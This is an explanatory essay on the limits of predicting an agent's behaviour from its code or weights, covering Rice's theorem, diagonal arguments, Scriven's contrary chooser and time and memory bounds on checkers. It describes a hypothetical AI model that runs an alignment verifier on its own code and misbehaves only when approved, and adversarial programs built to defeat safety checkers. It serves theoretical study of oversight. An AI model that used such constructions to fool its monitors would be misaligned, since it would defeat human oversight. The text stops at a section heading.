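# Does access to source code or weights make an agent's behaviour predictable? Diagonal and undecidability limits

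## What it means to have an agent's code and to predict it

Whether an agent's complete code makes its behaviour predictable depends on what one wants to predict, on which inputs and for which agents. Writers on AI safety and decision theory often rely on some version of the claim that if agent A has the source code of agent B, then A can find out what B will do. This seems to follow from the fact that a program determines, step by step, what a machine will do with each input it receives. Critics answer that computability theory, the branch of mathematics about which problems a program can solve at all, refuted the claim long ago. Both sides tend to leave unclear which predictions, inputs and agents they mean.

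*Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, shows how the dispute over predicting agents from their code usually starts. It responds to Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future AI threatens people who did not help to create it. Arguments about the basilisk often assume that one agent can read another's code and learn how it makes decisions. Against this assumption, the post cites Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about the questions that no general method can answer for all programs. If no method can tell what decision theory an arbitrary agent follows, the post suggests, then the blackmailer cannot know whether blackmail would work. By the same argument, even an agent that reads its own code could not determine how it makes decisions.

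The replies under the post objected to the word "arbitrary". Rice's theorem rules out a method that works on all programs, but people can still prove things about a particular one. For example, the one-line program "return 0" plainly halts. One reply pointed to Idris and Coq, programming languages in which, according to that reply, every program that passes the built-in checks will also halt. Another objected that the argument would prevent anyone from showing anything about any program. The replies are right about the logic. The post argues that because no method works for every B, A cannot learn this about the B in front of it, and that does not follow. But A may still be unable to learn what it wants to know, because the agents that people worry about are nothing like "return 0".

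### Programs, weights and agents

A program is a finite list of instructions for a computer, and its input is the data it receives when it runs. In a neural network, the instructions are short and reveal little because they specify only an architecture, which is a fixed pattern of arithmetic. Trained networks with the same architecture differ almost entirely in their weights, the numbers that training sets. A forward pass is one computation from input to output. A language model's forward pass gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A sampling rule then picks a token, the software appends it to the text, and the next forward pass begins.

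An agent is a program that chooses actions. When the agent runs on a language model, the program includes the weights, the sampling rule, the surrounding software, the memory and the tools. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, describe such an agent as a loop in which the model reads its context and selects a program and an input for a computing device to run. The device's output is added to the context, and the loop repeats until the model ends it. They stress that the weights are finite and a forward pass is a bounded computation, whereas a language model with an external memory can in principle carry out any computation. An overseer, meaning the person or program trying to predict what the agent will do, may therefore have all the weights but still lack much of the agent's program.

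An overseer who has all of an agent's code and weights still lacks some of what determines its behaviour. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, write the output of a language model as G(u, r), where u is the prompt and r is the seed, the string that settles all the model's random choices. The code and weights give the overseer G, but not u or r. Franco and Gershenson likewise treat an agent that makes random choices as equivalent to a deterministic agent that receives extra random bits as part of its input. For an agent that acts over time, the environment matters too. In the formal model of *The Relativity of AGI* (2026), the history of an agent's interactions depends on its code, on the environment that sets its task and on randomness from outside.

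An email assistant's actions tomorrow depend on the messages it receives, which nobody can learn by studying its weights. This kind of unpredictability has nothing to do with computability theory. It applies equally to a thermostat, since someone who fully understands the thermostat still can't tell when the heating will come on next Tuesday. Code can instead support a conditional prediction (on this input, with this seed, the agent will do that) or a general one (the agent will not do that on any input).

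### Three tasks that people confuse

A small agent can illustrate the difference. It receives a whole number n, from 1 upwards, and either presses a button or waits.

```
def agent(n):
    m = n
    while m != 1:
        if m % 2 == 0:
            m = m // 2
        else:
            m = 3 * m + 1
        if m == n:
            return "press"
    return "wait"
```

The agent takes a number, halves it if it is even or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats this with each result. It waits if it reaches 1 and presses if it returns to the number it started from.

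*Predicting one run* means finding out what the agent does on one known input. Starting from 12, the loop produces 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and then the agent waits. Starting from 27, the numbers rise as high as 9,232 and take 111 steps to reach 1, after which the agent also waits. Following the code until the loop ends is enough to predict both runs, but nothing in the ten lines guarantees that the loop will end for a number nobody has tried.

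*Checking every input* means establishing that no number makes the agent press. Nobody knows whether that is true. The agent's arithmetic is that of the Collatz conjecture, which Lothar Collatz introduced in 1937 and which holds that every starting number eventually reaches 1. Computers have confirmed the conjecture for all numbers up to about 2.36 × 10²¹, so any input that makes the agent press must be larger than that. More testing can raise this bound but cannot rule out every input, because there are infinitely many. An overseer can see the agent's whole program, which involves no chance, but has no proof that the agent never presses.

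*Judging every agent* means having a single method that does either of these jobs for every program anyone could write, not just the agent above. Results such as Rice's theorem concern this task. They do not rule out a proof about the button-presser, or prevent anyone from finding out what it does on 27.

Predicting even a single agent can require full generality if the prediction must cover every input. Franco and Gershenson construct one fixed agent that passes its input to a tool, waits for the tool to finish, and then does something dangerous. If the tool can run any program that the input describes, a method that predicted this agent on all inputs would have to determine which programs finish. Restricting the question to one agent therefore does not always avoid the problem. It does if the agent cannot run arbitrary programs without limit, or if the overseer cares only about particular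 inputs.

*SoK* (2025), a paper on the security of language-model agents, shows how easy it is to confuse the prediction tasks. It equates predicting where an agent will end up, "given an arbitrary input", with the halting problem (stated below), and infers that nobody can quantify the risk beforehand. The two are equivalent only if the agent can run any program for unlimited time and the predictor must succeed on every input. Even then, the inference fails, because quantifying a risk requires a probability, while solving the halting problem requires a definite answer.

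### Which questions a method can settle

Overseers mostly ask about behavioural properties, which depend only on what a program does. Textual properties depend on how the code is written. Whether the code contains the word *press* is a textual property, and a search can settle it. Whether the program returns *press* on some input is a behavioural one. Suppose mathematicians proved that the agent above never presses. Deleting the two lines about pressing would then give a shorter program that returns the same results on every input, so the two programs would share all their behavioural properties but differ in their text. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) classes compliance with a policy on a program's effects as behavioural, and *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives the example of an agent staying within its refund limit. In the strict sense, the number of steps a program takes is not behavioural,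 because a fast program and a slow one can return the same results.

A yes-or-no question about programs is decidable if one procedure always stops with the right answer on every instance. A question about a single program can never be undecidable, since one of the two procedures "print yes" and "print no" gives the right answer, even if nobody can tell which. Whether the ten-line agent ever presses is therefore an unsolved question, but not an undecidable one. Franco and Gershenson prove something similar about their fixed agent. For any limit on input length, a finite table of the dangerous inputs exists, so the question is decidable up to that limit, but no algorithm can produce the right table for every limit. So even when a question is decidable, an overseer may have no usable way to answer it.

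Some properties are only confirmable, meaning that a procedure eventually outputs "yes" for every program that has the property, but for a program that lacks it, the procedure never outputs "yes" and may run forever. "Presses on some input" is one example. A procedure can run the program on input 1 for one step, then on inputs 1 and 2 for two steps each, then on the first three inputs for three steps each, and so on. This search will find an input that makes the program press if there is one, and otherwise will run forever. Overseers would like to confirm that a program never presses, but no procedure can do this for every program that never presses.

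The standard example of an undecidable problem is the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed independently in the 1930s that no general procedure can solve this for all possible pairs of program and input (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*). If a program does halt, one can confirm this by running it and waiting. The theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, and that condition matters a good deal when the program is a neural network on real hardware.

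Turing (1950) restated the result for a machine that answers questions. If such a machine is asked whether another machine will ever answer "Yes" to any question, then for some choices of the other machine its reply will be wrong or will never come. An overseer might well prefer no answer to a wrong one. A checker is sound if it never approves a program that lacks the required property, and complete if it approves every program that has it. Either is trivial to achieve alone. As Amer and colleagues observe of the filters they study, a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that approves everything is complete (they call this "permissive"). A more sensible checker for the button might approve only programs whose every return statement contains a fixed word other than "press". It would be sound, but it would reject the ten-line agent even if that agent would never return "press".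 According to *Intent-Driven Computing*, no analysis of a behavioural property can be sound, complete and sure to finish for arbitrary programs.

### What counts as a prediction

A predictor is a procedure that takes an agent's code or weights, and usually an input, and returns a forecast of what the agent will do. The forecast can be exact, naming one output, or probabilistic, assigning probabilities to several. If the agent draws random numbers, the overseer may know the exact odds but not the draw, as when someone has a language model's forward pass but not the seed. If the agent uses no randomness, a probability reflects calculation that the overseer has not done. For example, someone could be 99 per cent sure that the ten-line agent waits when given some thirty-digit number, and might become certain either way by running the program.

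A forecast can be good enough to imitate a machine without being good enough to predict its next output. In Turing's example, a digital computer cannot predict exactly what a differential analyser, an analogue calculating machine, will type when asked for the value of π. But it can imitate the analyser by choosing among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities, and an interrogator would struggle to tell the two machines apart. This would not help an overseer who needed to know whether the next answer would be 3.16.

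A predictor may also abstain. It could run the ten-line agent for a million steps, report the result if there is one, and otherwise return "unknown". Such a predictor is never wrong, and it is more useful the less often it abstains. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) studies the limits of checkers that may abstain when assessing AI agents. Impossibility results for exact predictors that must always answer do not automatically apply to predictors that abstain or give probabilities, and many disagreements about predicting AI come from overlooking this.

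### Why determinism is not enough

A deterministic agent can surprise even someone who has its code, if that person has not worked out what the code will do. Turing answered the objection that a machine can never "take us by surprise" by saying that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had not done "sufficient calculation to decide what to expect" of them. He thought the objection rested on a fallacy to which philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone, the assumption that a mind that knows a fact also immediately knows all its consequences.

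Turing still thought machines were predictable in principle. In the same article he wrote that the initial state of a digital machine and its input signals seem to make all its future states predictable. He thought this more feasible than Laplace's idea of predicting the universe from the positions and velocities of its particles, because small errors in a digital machine do not grow into large ones. Machines surprised him because he had not done the work needed to predict them. Alfonseca and colleagues placed his remark at the head of their paper on undecidability, where it fits rather badly, since undecidability is about what no general method could achieve with any amount of work. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), a reply to that paper from researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, draws a similar distinction. It holds that people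 routinely predict some consequences of running a specific piece of code, but also that complex AI systems may be unpredictable in practice and dangerous for that reason.

Turing set his readers a challenge that shows how much having the code can help with prediction. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage, that answered one sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the reply to a number not yet tried. Someone with the program and a second machine could easily have predicted the reply by replay, which means running a copy on the same input. But replay needs the input in advance, and on an equally fast machine it takes as long as the original. If the copy starts only when the agent does, the overseer learns what the agent will do only as the agent does it.

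## The program that asks for its own prediction and does the opposite

Since replay takes as long as the agent itself, an overseer might want a predictor that answers before the agent acts. Call it `predict`. It takes the text of a program, always stops, and always answers either "press" or "wait". To make its task easier, suppose it has to be right only about programs that do eventually print one of those two words. About all others it may answer anything. Even so, no such predictor can exist, because someone could write this program:

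```
me = own_code()
forecast = predict(me)
if forecast == "press":
    print("wait")
else:
    print("press")
```

The first line stores the program's own text under the name `me`. The second runs the predictor on that text and keeps the answer. The other four lines print whichever word the predictor did not give. If `predict` returns "press" for this program, the program prints "wait", and if it returns "wait", the program prints "press". Because `predict` always stops, the program also stops after printing one of the two words. `predict` therefore has to be right about this program, but either answer it can give is wrong.

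This is called a diagonal program, after Georg Cantor's proof that no list contains every real number. Cantor described a number that differs from the first number on the list in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on down the diagonal. The proof that no program can solve the halting problem uses the same method. The argument here applies to any program `predict` that the agent can run, whether it simulates the agent, inspects its weights or searches for a mathematical proof.

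The diagonal argument shows that every predictor fails on some agent. This is much weaker than showing that a single agent defeats every predictor, which no agent can do. A second predictor could recognise the program above, run `predict` on it and correctly report the opposite of the result. Someone could then write a new program that calls the second predictor and does the opposite of what it predicts.

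### How a program can contain its own code

The call to `own_code` looks suspicious, since a program that contained a full copy of its own text would seem to have to be longer than itself. Programmers avoid this by storing a draft of the program with a gap in it, along with an instruction to fill the gap with the draft. They use the method to write quines, programs that print their own text. Here it is applied to the diagonal program, in the language Python:

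```
t = 't = %r\nme = t %% t\nprint("wait" if predict(me) == "press" else "press")'
me = t % t
print("wait" if predict(me) == "press" else "press")
```

The first line stores the draft, in which `%r` marks the gap. The second line, `t % t`, puts a quoted copy of the draft into the gap. In the draft, `\n` stands for a line break, and `%%` becomes a single per cent sign. The result, `me`, matches the three lines above character for character. The third line runs the predictor on `me` and prints the word it did not predict. The program still needs the code of `predict`, but a programmer could paste that into the draft too.

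Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem shows that this always works. Let Q be any program that takes a program text x and an ordinary input y. The theorem provides a program e that, on every input y, does exactly what Q does when given e's own text and y. To build e, let s(p) be the text of a program that, on input y, runs p on the pair (p, y). We get s(p) by copying p into a fixed frame. Let r be a program that, on the pair (x, y), runs Q on (s(x), y), and let e be s(r). On input y, e runs r on (r, y), which runs Q on (s(r), y), which is (e, y). In the Python program, `t` corresponds to r, and `t % t` to s(r). According to *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, the theorem holds for any language that can express every computation and has an interpreter.

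A real agent may not need the trick, because a program on an ordinary computer can copy its own bytes from memory, as Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They use this to describe an AI model that would fool any verifier meant to distinguish aligned models from misaligned ones. On most inputs the model behaves like an ordinary one. On at least one input it runs the verifier on its own bytes and, if the verifier approves it, returns an output that the verifier should have ruled out.

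### What the argument needs

The contradiction arises only if the predictor commits to one answer and the agent can obtain or compute that answer before acting, then does the opposite. If any of these conditions fails, the predictor may succeed.

An overseer can try to keep the prediction secret, since an agent that has neither the prediction nor the code and data behind it can do the opposite only by luck. Secrecy protects a prediction about a particular agent, but it doesn't make a predictor right about every program, because a program containing a copy of `predict` exists whether or not anyone has published `predict`. Private random numbers don't make the predictor right about every program either. If the predictor tosses a limited number of coins that the agent cannot see, the agent can go through all possible outcomes, work out which answer the predictor gives more often, and do the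 opposite. The predictor will then be right at most half the time.

A deadline can also prevent the agent from computing its own forecast and doing the opposite. If the agent must choose by noon whether to press or wait, but needs until one o'clock to compute the forecast, it has to choose without the forecast. The overseer can read in the agent's code which rule it follows when time runs out.

Having the prediction in time makes an agent unpredictable only if its response to each possible answer would make that answer false. The one-line program `print(predict(me))`, with `me` supplied as before, prints its own forecast, so `predict` is right whichever word it returns. A program that reads the forecast and then waits regardless is just as easy to predict.

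In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to show, without using a contrary agent, that no method can predict whether a sufficiently intelligent AI is safe. They assume that no intelligent system can be certain of the result of its deliberation before it deliberates. They also assume that the prediction method would have to be simpler than the AI, so that a sufficiently intelligent AI could run it on itself. The AI would then know the result in advance, which contradicts the first assumption. An advantage of this argument is that it concerns a single highly intelligent agent rather than all programs. But they acknowledge that they have only intuition to support the first assumption, and a prediction of safety does not seem to conflict with it. A chess player can be sure that she will make a legal move before she knows which one she will choose. The second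 assumption might also be false, because an overseer with more computing power than the agent might use a method that is not simpler than the agent.

The contradiction also disappears if the predictor may answer "unknown". Given that answer, the six-line program presses the button, because its `else` branch covers every answer except "press". The overseer doesn't receive a false forecast, but also gets no warning that the program will press the button.

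A sound checker that can abstain still fails to approve some harmless programs. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* considers checkers that approve a program only when they find a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a procedure can verify. For any sound checker of programs that never press the button, we can write a program that searches for a certificate of its own harmlessness and presses the button if it finds one. If a certificate existed, the program would find it and press the button, so a sound checker can never certify this program. The search therefore never ends, and the program is harmless but never approved. Anyone who knows that the checker is sound can conclude from this argument that the program is harmless, so the limit is specific to this checker.

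Such a program needs little code beyond the checker's own. In that preprint, Tomás Pérez-Acle built one for each of four simple checkers, which were 64 to 409 characters long. Each program added 938 to 949 characters to its checker's code. None of the checkers certified its program, and none of the programs performed the forbidden operation in 100,000 steps.

### Scriven's contrary chooser

Philosophers reached a similar argument by thinking about people. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, started from self-defeating predictions, such as an election forecast that changes how people vote. Psychologists already knew that announcing a prediction can falsify it. Scriven argued that the obvious remedy, keeping the prediction secret, fails if the person it is about can work it out.

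Scriven's argument has a predictor who tries to infer a choice from a body of information, and a rational chooser with at least two options. The chooser values surprising the predictor more than the largest difference in value between the options, and so would rather take the worst option unpredicted than the best one predicted. The chooser also knows what information the predictor has and can work out what it implies before choosing. Suppose the information correctly implied that the chooser would take option *m*. The chooser would draw the same inference, realise that the predictor expected *m*, and take something else. So the information implies either a false prediction or none at all.

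Scriven distinguished doing the opposite of a prediction from choosing at random. If a person chooses among *n* options with a good randomiser, the predictor has one chance in *n* of guessing right, which makes human choice only as unpredictable as a roulette wheel. In his argument, the predictor fails because no rational inference can lead to the right answer. He allowed that the predictor might still guess correctly, but did not count this as prediction because the predictor could have no confidence in the guess.

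One objection is that a third person could watch both the predictor and the chooser and predict everything. Scriven replied that the chooser might defy the third person's prediction too, although a chooser with *n* options can falsify at most *n* − 1 different predictions at once. With two options, if one observer predicts "press" and another predicts "wait", one of them must be right.

Scriven applied his result to machines as well as people, noting that contrariness is easy to program. He concluded that determinism does not make every system predictable, even in principle, although someone could still use exact laws to explain the choice afterwards. He compared the result to Gödel's theorem, which shows that certain mathematical systems always leave some formula unprovable, however they are strengthened. Similarly, more knowledge about the chooser makes new predictions possible, but once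 the chooser has that knowledge too, some choices still cannot be predicted.

Scriven used an experiment to answer the complaint that he had assumed the chooser could always do otherwise. Someone guesses whether he will turn his head left or right and announces the guess, and he then turns it the other way. Each guess has an even chance of matching what an all-knowing predictor would have said, so the chance that none of ten guesses matched is about one in a thousand. He has therefore almost certainly defied at least one prediction that full knowledge would have produced. The experiment shows that a person can act against a prediction he hears. But because he hears it, he doesn't have to calculate it, and Scriven simply stipulated that the chooser could do that calculation in time.

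### Lewis and Richardson on having enough time

David Lewis and Jane Richardson attacked that stipulation in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966). They pointed out that the argument needs both the predictor and the chooser to finish their calculations. If the predictor runs out of time, its failure shows only that this predictor was not good enough. If the chooser runs out of time, the chooser never learns the prediction and cannot defy it. How much calculation each needs depends on how much the other does.

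The problem is easiest to see when the predictor works by replaying the agent and the agent works by running the predictor. Suppose the predictor takes *p* steps and the agent takes *a*. The predictor has to carry out all the agent's steps and then report the result, so *p* > *a*. The agent has to carry out all the predictor's steps and then do the opposite, so *a* > *p*. No two numbers satisfy both inequalities. If `predict` worked by replay, running it on the six-line program would start a copy of the program, which would call `predict`, which would start another copy, and so on. Neither would finish, so `predict` would violate the requirement that it always stop.

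"Both can have enough time" is therefore ambiguous. It could mean that for any agent there could be a predictor with enough time to finish, and for any predictor there could be an agent with enough time to finish. It could also mean that there could be a pair in which each has enough time against the other. The first reading can be true even if the second is false. Lewis and Richardson call the second the Compatibility Premise, and accuse Scriven of relying on it without noticing. They don't prove it false, but they find no reason to believe it, and think that its leading to Scriven's conclusion is reason enough to reject it.

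When both parties are programs, the predictor need not replay the agent's run. It might find a shortcut and finish before the agent does. But if the agent still has time to copy the predictor's calculation, it will do the opposite of what the shortcut predicts. A predictor that is always right must therefore leave a contrary agent too little time to copy its calculation, as Lewis and Richardson suspected.

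Their reply is consistent with the computability result. The proof about `predict` starts with a fixed predictor and then constructs a program that runs slightly longer, which is allowed because the program has no deadline. Lewis and Richardson accept that every predictor has some agent it cannot predict, but they deny that any single agent could be unpredictable to every predictor, which is what they take Scriven to claim.

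Lewis and Richardson also considered an agent that postpones its choice until it has worked out what the predictor will say. Such an agent would outlast any predictor with a fixed limit. But if an agent can be unlimited, so can a predictor, and then neither would stop calculating until it had finished. If either did finish, the other could eventually finish too, and the Compatibility Premise would be true after all. If the premise is false, both calculate forever. Lewis and Richardson did not accept that this is possible even in principle, and an agent that did so would never press the button anyway.

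Many people first respond to Scriven that the predictor should reverse its prediction. Lewis and Richardson answer on Scriven's behalf that the agent copies the whole calculation, including any reversals, and then does the opposite of the final prediction. Reversing the prediction works only if the agent stops at an earlier stage of the calculation.

### When the agent sees the forecast

Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, deny that the paradox depends on speed. In their version, a predictor has to print 0 or 1 at a fixed time, and the agent sees the printout before choosing 0 or 1. If P is the prediction and A is the agent's action, the predictor has to make P = A, but the agent is built so that A = not-P. The predictor therefore has to solve P = not-P, which has no solution however much it knows and however fast it calculates.

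The situation is still determinate. Suppose the predictor is set to print 0 whenever it cannot find a solution. The agent will then choose 1, and anyone who understands the mechanism can know this in advance. Rummens and Cuypers add that even the predictor can compute this. It cannot print 1, though, because the agent would then choose 0.

They conclude that there are two kinds of predictability. An observer outside a deterministic universe who knew its laws and its exact state at one time could work out everything that will happen, which they call external predictability. Embedded predictability would require a system inside the universe to do the same, which they argue is impossible even if the universe is deterministic. They reject calculating speed as the explanation because their agent has a fixed amount of time to react.

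They are right about their own example, but it does not refute Lewis and Richardson, who also grant that an agent told the prediction can defy it. An agent that reads the prediction from a printout does not have to copy the predictor's calculation, so it does not need to run longer than the predictor. Who has enough time matters only when the agent must work out the prediction for itself.

The difficulty also arises only when the agent sees the forecast. A second observer inside the same universe could write "1" in a notebook that the agent will never read, and be right. Rummens and Cuypers say that no predictor within the universe can foresee the agent's choice, whatever its computing power, but this holds only for a predictor whose answer reaches the agent. Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, likewise denies that the paradox shows a deterministic universe to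 be fundamentally unpredictable. For an overseer who wants to forecast a contrary agent, hiding the forecast is therefore more useful than adding computing power.

### Wolpert's theorems on inference devices

The diagonal argument also applies beyond programs. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) proves a version for anything that answers yes-or-no questions about the universe it belongs to, whether by predicting, observing or remembering. Let U be a set of possible histories of the universe. An inference device is a pair of functions, X and Y, on U. For a history *u*, X(*u*) describes how someone has set the device up, including the question they put to it, and Y(*u*) is its answer, 1 for yes and −1 for no. The device infers a quantity if, for each value the quantity could have, some set-up makes its answer to "does the quantity have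 this value?" correct in every history with that set-up.

No device can infer its own answer. Suppose a device is asked, in effect, whether its answer will be no. To be correct, its answer Y(*u*) would have to equal −Y(*u*), which is impossible because Y(*u*) is either 1 or −1. Wolpert takes the prediction case to refute Laplace, on one reading, because even a deterministic universe could not contain an intellect that reliably predicted all of the universe's future.

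His second theorem is that two devices cannot both infer each other's answers if they are independent, meaning that setting one up never limits how someone can set up the other. Suppose they could, and write Y and Y′ for their answers, with 1 for yes and −1 for no. Some set-up of the first device would guarantee that it correctly reports the second one's answer, so Y = Y′. Some set-up of the second would guarantee that it correctly reports whether the first one's answer is no, so Y′ = −Y. Since the devices are independent, some possible history contains both set-ups, and in that history Y = −Y, which is impossible.

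These proofs use no computability theory. Wolpert notes that the theorems would hold in a finite universe, in one without chaos or quantum effects, and for devices more powerful than any computer. They would hold even if the device gave its answer after the event. Some inferences remain impossible even though his definition of inference is generous enough to count right answers reached by accident.

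The results still do not prevent a device from predicting the weather, or a vast number of other things. If there are many devices, all independent of one another, one of them may be able to infer the answers of all the rest. For an overseer and an agent, the second theorem rules out only mutual prediction, so the overseer may be able to predict every answer the agent gives if the agent cannot do the same to the overseer. The theorem does not apply if the two are not independent, for example if the overseer's setup partly determines the agent's.

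### What changes with a limit on running time

In practice, nobody lets an agent run forever. Suppose the overseer asks only whether a program will press the button within T steps. Running the program for T steps and watching answers this for every program. But this is replay again, and an overseer would like a checker that reads the code and answers sooner.

Pérez-Acle proves in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* that no checker can be both always correct and much faster than replay on every program. For each T, he constructs a program that runs the checker on the program's own code with budget T. The program presses if the checker predicts that it will not press within T steps, and stops without pressing if the checker predicts that it will.

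Let *t* be the number of steps the checker takes on this program. Running the checker inside another program adds some overhead, so the program has the verdict after at most *c*(*t* + ℓ) steps, where *c* is a constant that depends on the checker and ℓ is the length of the checker's input. It then needs at most *c*₀ more steps to act. If all this takes fewer than T steps, the program acts within the budget and the verdict is wrong. An always-correct checker must therefore satisfy

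*c*(*t* + ℓ) ≥ T − *c*₀.

For large T, this means that *t* is at least some fixed fraction of T. (The formula assumes that simulation slows a program down by no more than a constant factor, as on a standard model of a computer with random-access memory. For less efficient machines Pérez-Acle gives a weaker bound.)

The bound is severe because the program is short. Only the number T in it depends on the budget, and writing T in binary takes only about log₂ T bits, so a budget of a trillion steps adds 40 bits. If *c* were 10, the checker would still need about 100 billion steps to check a program that might fit on a single page.

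A correct checker avoids the contradiction by taking so long that the program is still waiting for the verdict after T steps. The program has not pressed by then, so "will not press within T steps" is true. But if nobody stops the program at that point, it will eventually receive this verdict and press, so the guarantee depends on the reliability of the mechanism that enforces the time limit.

Pérez-Acle also ran the construction on eight checkers, with budgets that doubled from 8 steps to 1,024. For each checker and each budget, a generator wrote a program designed to defeat that checker. The checker that simulated the whole budget took T + 1 steps and was right all eight times. It was also right in all 40 cases of a separate test on ordinary programs. The other seven checkers were wrong about their own adversaries at every budget:

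- One simulated only half the budget. Its adversary pressed at step T/2 + 3, just after the checker had stopped looking.
- Another simulated √T steps.
- One searched the program's text for the forbidden operation.
- One judged programs by their length.
- Two gave fixed verdicts, one always approving and the other always rejecting.
- The last tossed a coin.

The coin-tosser should have been right about half the time against an adversary that could not predict the toss. It presumably failed every time because the experiments used fixed random seeds, which let the adversary reproduce the toss. The adversaries' code stayed at a few hundred characters for every budget. The test confirms that the construction works as the proof describes but adds little evidence beyond it, since the generator used each checker's code to write a program that would defeat that checker.

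*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* is a preprint by one author, who reports using AI tools for tasks that included checking proofs. Accepting its time bound takes little trust in the new work, however, because the bound adapts the argument behind the time-hierarchy theorem. This classical result of complexity theory shows that machines with sufficiently more time can solve problems that machines with less time cannot. Its proof builds a machine that simulates others for a limited time and then does the opposite of what they do. The new bound does not limit average running time, and it applies only to checkers that are right about every program, whereas a checker that may abstain can be fast.

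### What changes with a limit on memory

Real machines also have finite memory, so in principle a procedure can answer every question about them. A program confined to *m* bits of memory, including its record of which instruction comes next, can be in at most 2^*m* states. If it has not pressed after 2^*m* steps, it must have repeated a state, and because it is deterministic, it will loop forever without pressing.

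This makes the question decidable, but not practical to decide. A program with 100 bits of memory, less than 13 bytes, can pass through about 1.3 × 10³⁰ states. A computer simulating a billion steps per second could need about 40 trillion years to finish. Pérez-Acle applies the time bound with T = 2^*m* and concludes that an always-correct checker needs on the order of 2^*m* steps for some program with only about *m* bits of code.

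That conclusion covers checkers that handle every program with a budget of 2^*m* steps, including programs that use more than *m* bits of memory. The proof does not extend to a checker that only has to be right about programs that use at most *m* bits, because the adversary needs enough memory to run the checker. Nobody has proved that this narrower task takes exponential time. Such a proof would settle a famous open problem by showing that some tasks need little memory but an impractical amount of time.

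A program that runs the checker needs enough memory to do so, which gives a separate bound on the checker's memory. Suppose a checker uses *s* bits of memory and is always correct about programs that use at most *m* bits. A program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts needs *s* bits plus a small extra amount that depends on the length of the checker's code. If that total were at most *m*, the checker would have to judge this program and would be wrong. So *s* can be only slightly smaller than *m*, if it is smaller at all.

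An overseer needs only about twice the agent's memory to find out by replay whether the agent ever presses, though the replay may take longer than anyone can wait. The overseer can store one copy of the program's state and a counter that runs up to 2^*m*, which together take about 2*m* bits, plus a little for the simulation itself. Melo and colleagues therefore exaggerate the memory needed when they write that establishing a property of any finite computer takes a much bigger computer, which would need a still bigger one to check it, and so on without end.

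## Why no method can judge every program

If a program has limited time or memory, replay will eventually settle whether it presses the button. Without such a limit, an overseer who has watched a program for a year without seeing it press the button can't tell whether it ever will. No method that works from the code and always gives an answer is right about every program. The proof starts with the simpler question of whether a program ever stops.

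### Why halting is undecidable

Suppose someone has written a procedure `halts(p, x)` that always finishes and correctly reports whether program `p` stops on input `x`. The text of a program is a string of characters, so a program can take another program, or even itself, as input. Someone could therefore write this:

```
def contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p):
        while True:
            pass
    return "done"
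```

Given a program `p`, `contrary` uses `halts` to check whether `p` would stop when run on its own text. If it would, `contrary` loops forever, and if it would not, `contrary` stops. When `contrary` runs on its own text, it therefore loops forever if `halts` reports that it will stop, and stops if `halts` reports that it will loop forever. Either report is wrong, so `halts` cannot exist.

The six-line program that did the opposite of its forecast used the same trick, but `contrary` receives its own text as input and so does not need Kleene's recursion theorem. Christopher Strachey published a short proof about ordinary computer programs in *The Computer Journal* in 1965. Several people disagreed with him in the same volume, according to a blog post by egdaylight.

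The proof needs `halts` to be right about every program, because `contrary` contains a copy of `halts`. Suppose `halts` only had to be right about programs of up to a thousand characters that take no input. There are finitely many of these, so a table of the right answers exists. `contrary` would have to contain that table, so it would be much too long to be listed there, and the contradiction would not arise.

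### From halting to Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem extends this result to every behavioural property that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can decide which programs have such a property. The proof is a reduction that turns every instance of the halting problem into a question about whether a particular program has the property, so a procedure that could answer every such question would also solve the halting problem.

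Let `idle` be a program that runs forever on every input without doing anything visible. Suppose that `idle` lacks the property in question. (If it has the property, we can use the opposite property instead, since a method that decides one also decides the other.) Some program has the property, so choose one and call it `q`. Then for any program `M` and input `w`, we can write:

```
def combined(x):
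    M(w)         # run M on w, blocking its actions and output
    return q(x)
```

If `M` stops on `w`, `combined` then does whatever `q` does on each input, so it has the property. If `M` never stops on `w`, `combined` does nothing visible, just like `idle`, so it lacks the property. If a procedure could decide the property for every program, we could therefore run it on `combined` to determine whether `M` stops on `w`. This would work for every `M` and `w`, which is impossible because halting is undecidable.

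The proof relies on the property being behavioural when it concludes that `combined` has the property because `q` does. The two programs have different texts, and `combined` is slower, so if the property concerned length or running time, `combined` could lack it even if `q` had it. The proof also relies on the method accepting every program, because `combined` contains `M`, which can be any program. A method that accepted only programs without open-ended loops could refuse `combined` as input.

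Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, restates Rice's theorem in terms of traits. A trait is any set of machines, whether defined by what they do or by how they work. Some traits, such as having twelve states, can be checked by counting, so Fox's version of the theorem covers only behavioural traits. He points out that other traits can be undecidable too.

A simple example is the trait of having an even number of characters and stopping on every input. Adding a space to a program can change whether it has this trait, so the trait is not behavioural. But we can make any program's length even by adding a space if needed, so a method that decided this trait would also decide whether an arbitrary program stops on every input. Fox's own example is the set of machines that have exactly *n* states and stop on every input. This example needs more care than he gives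 it, because with a fixed set of tape symbols only finitely many machines have *n* states, so a finite table could list the right answers.

### Run a program, then do harm

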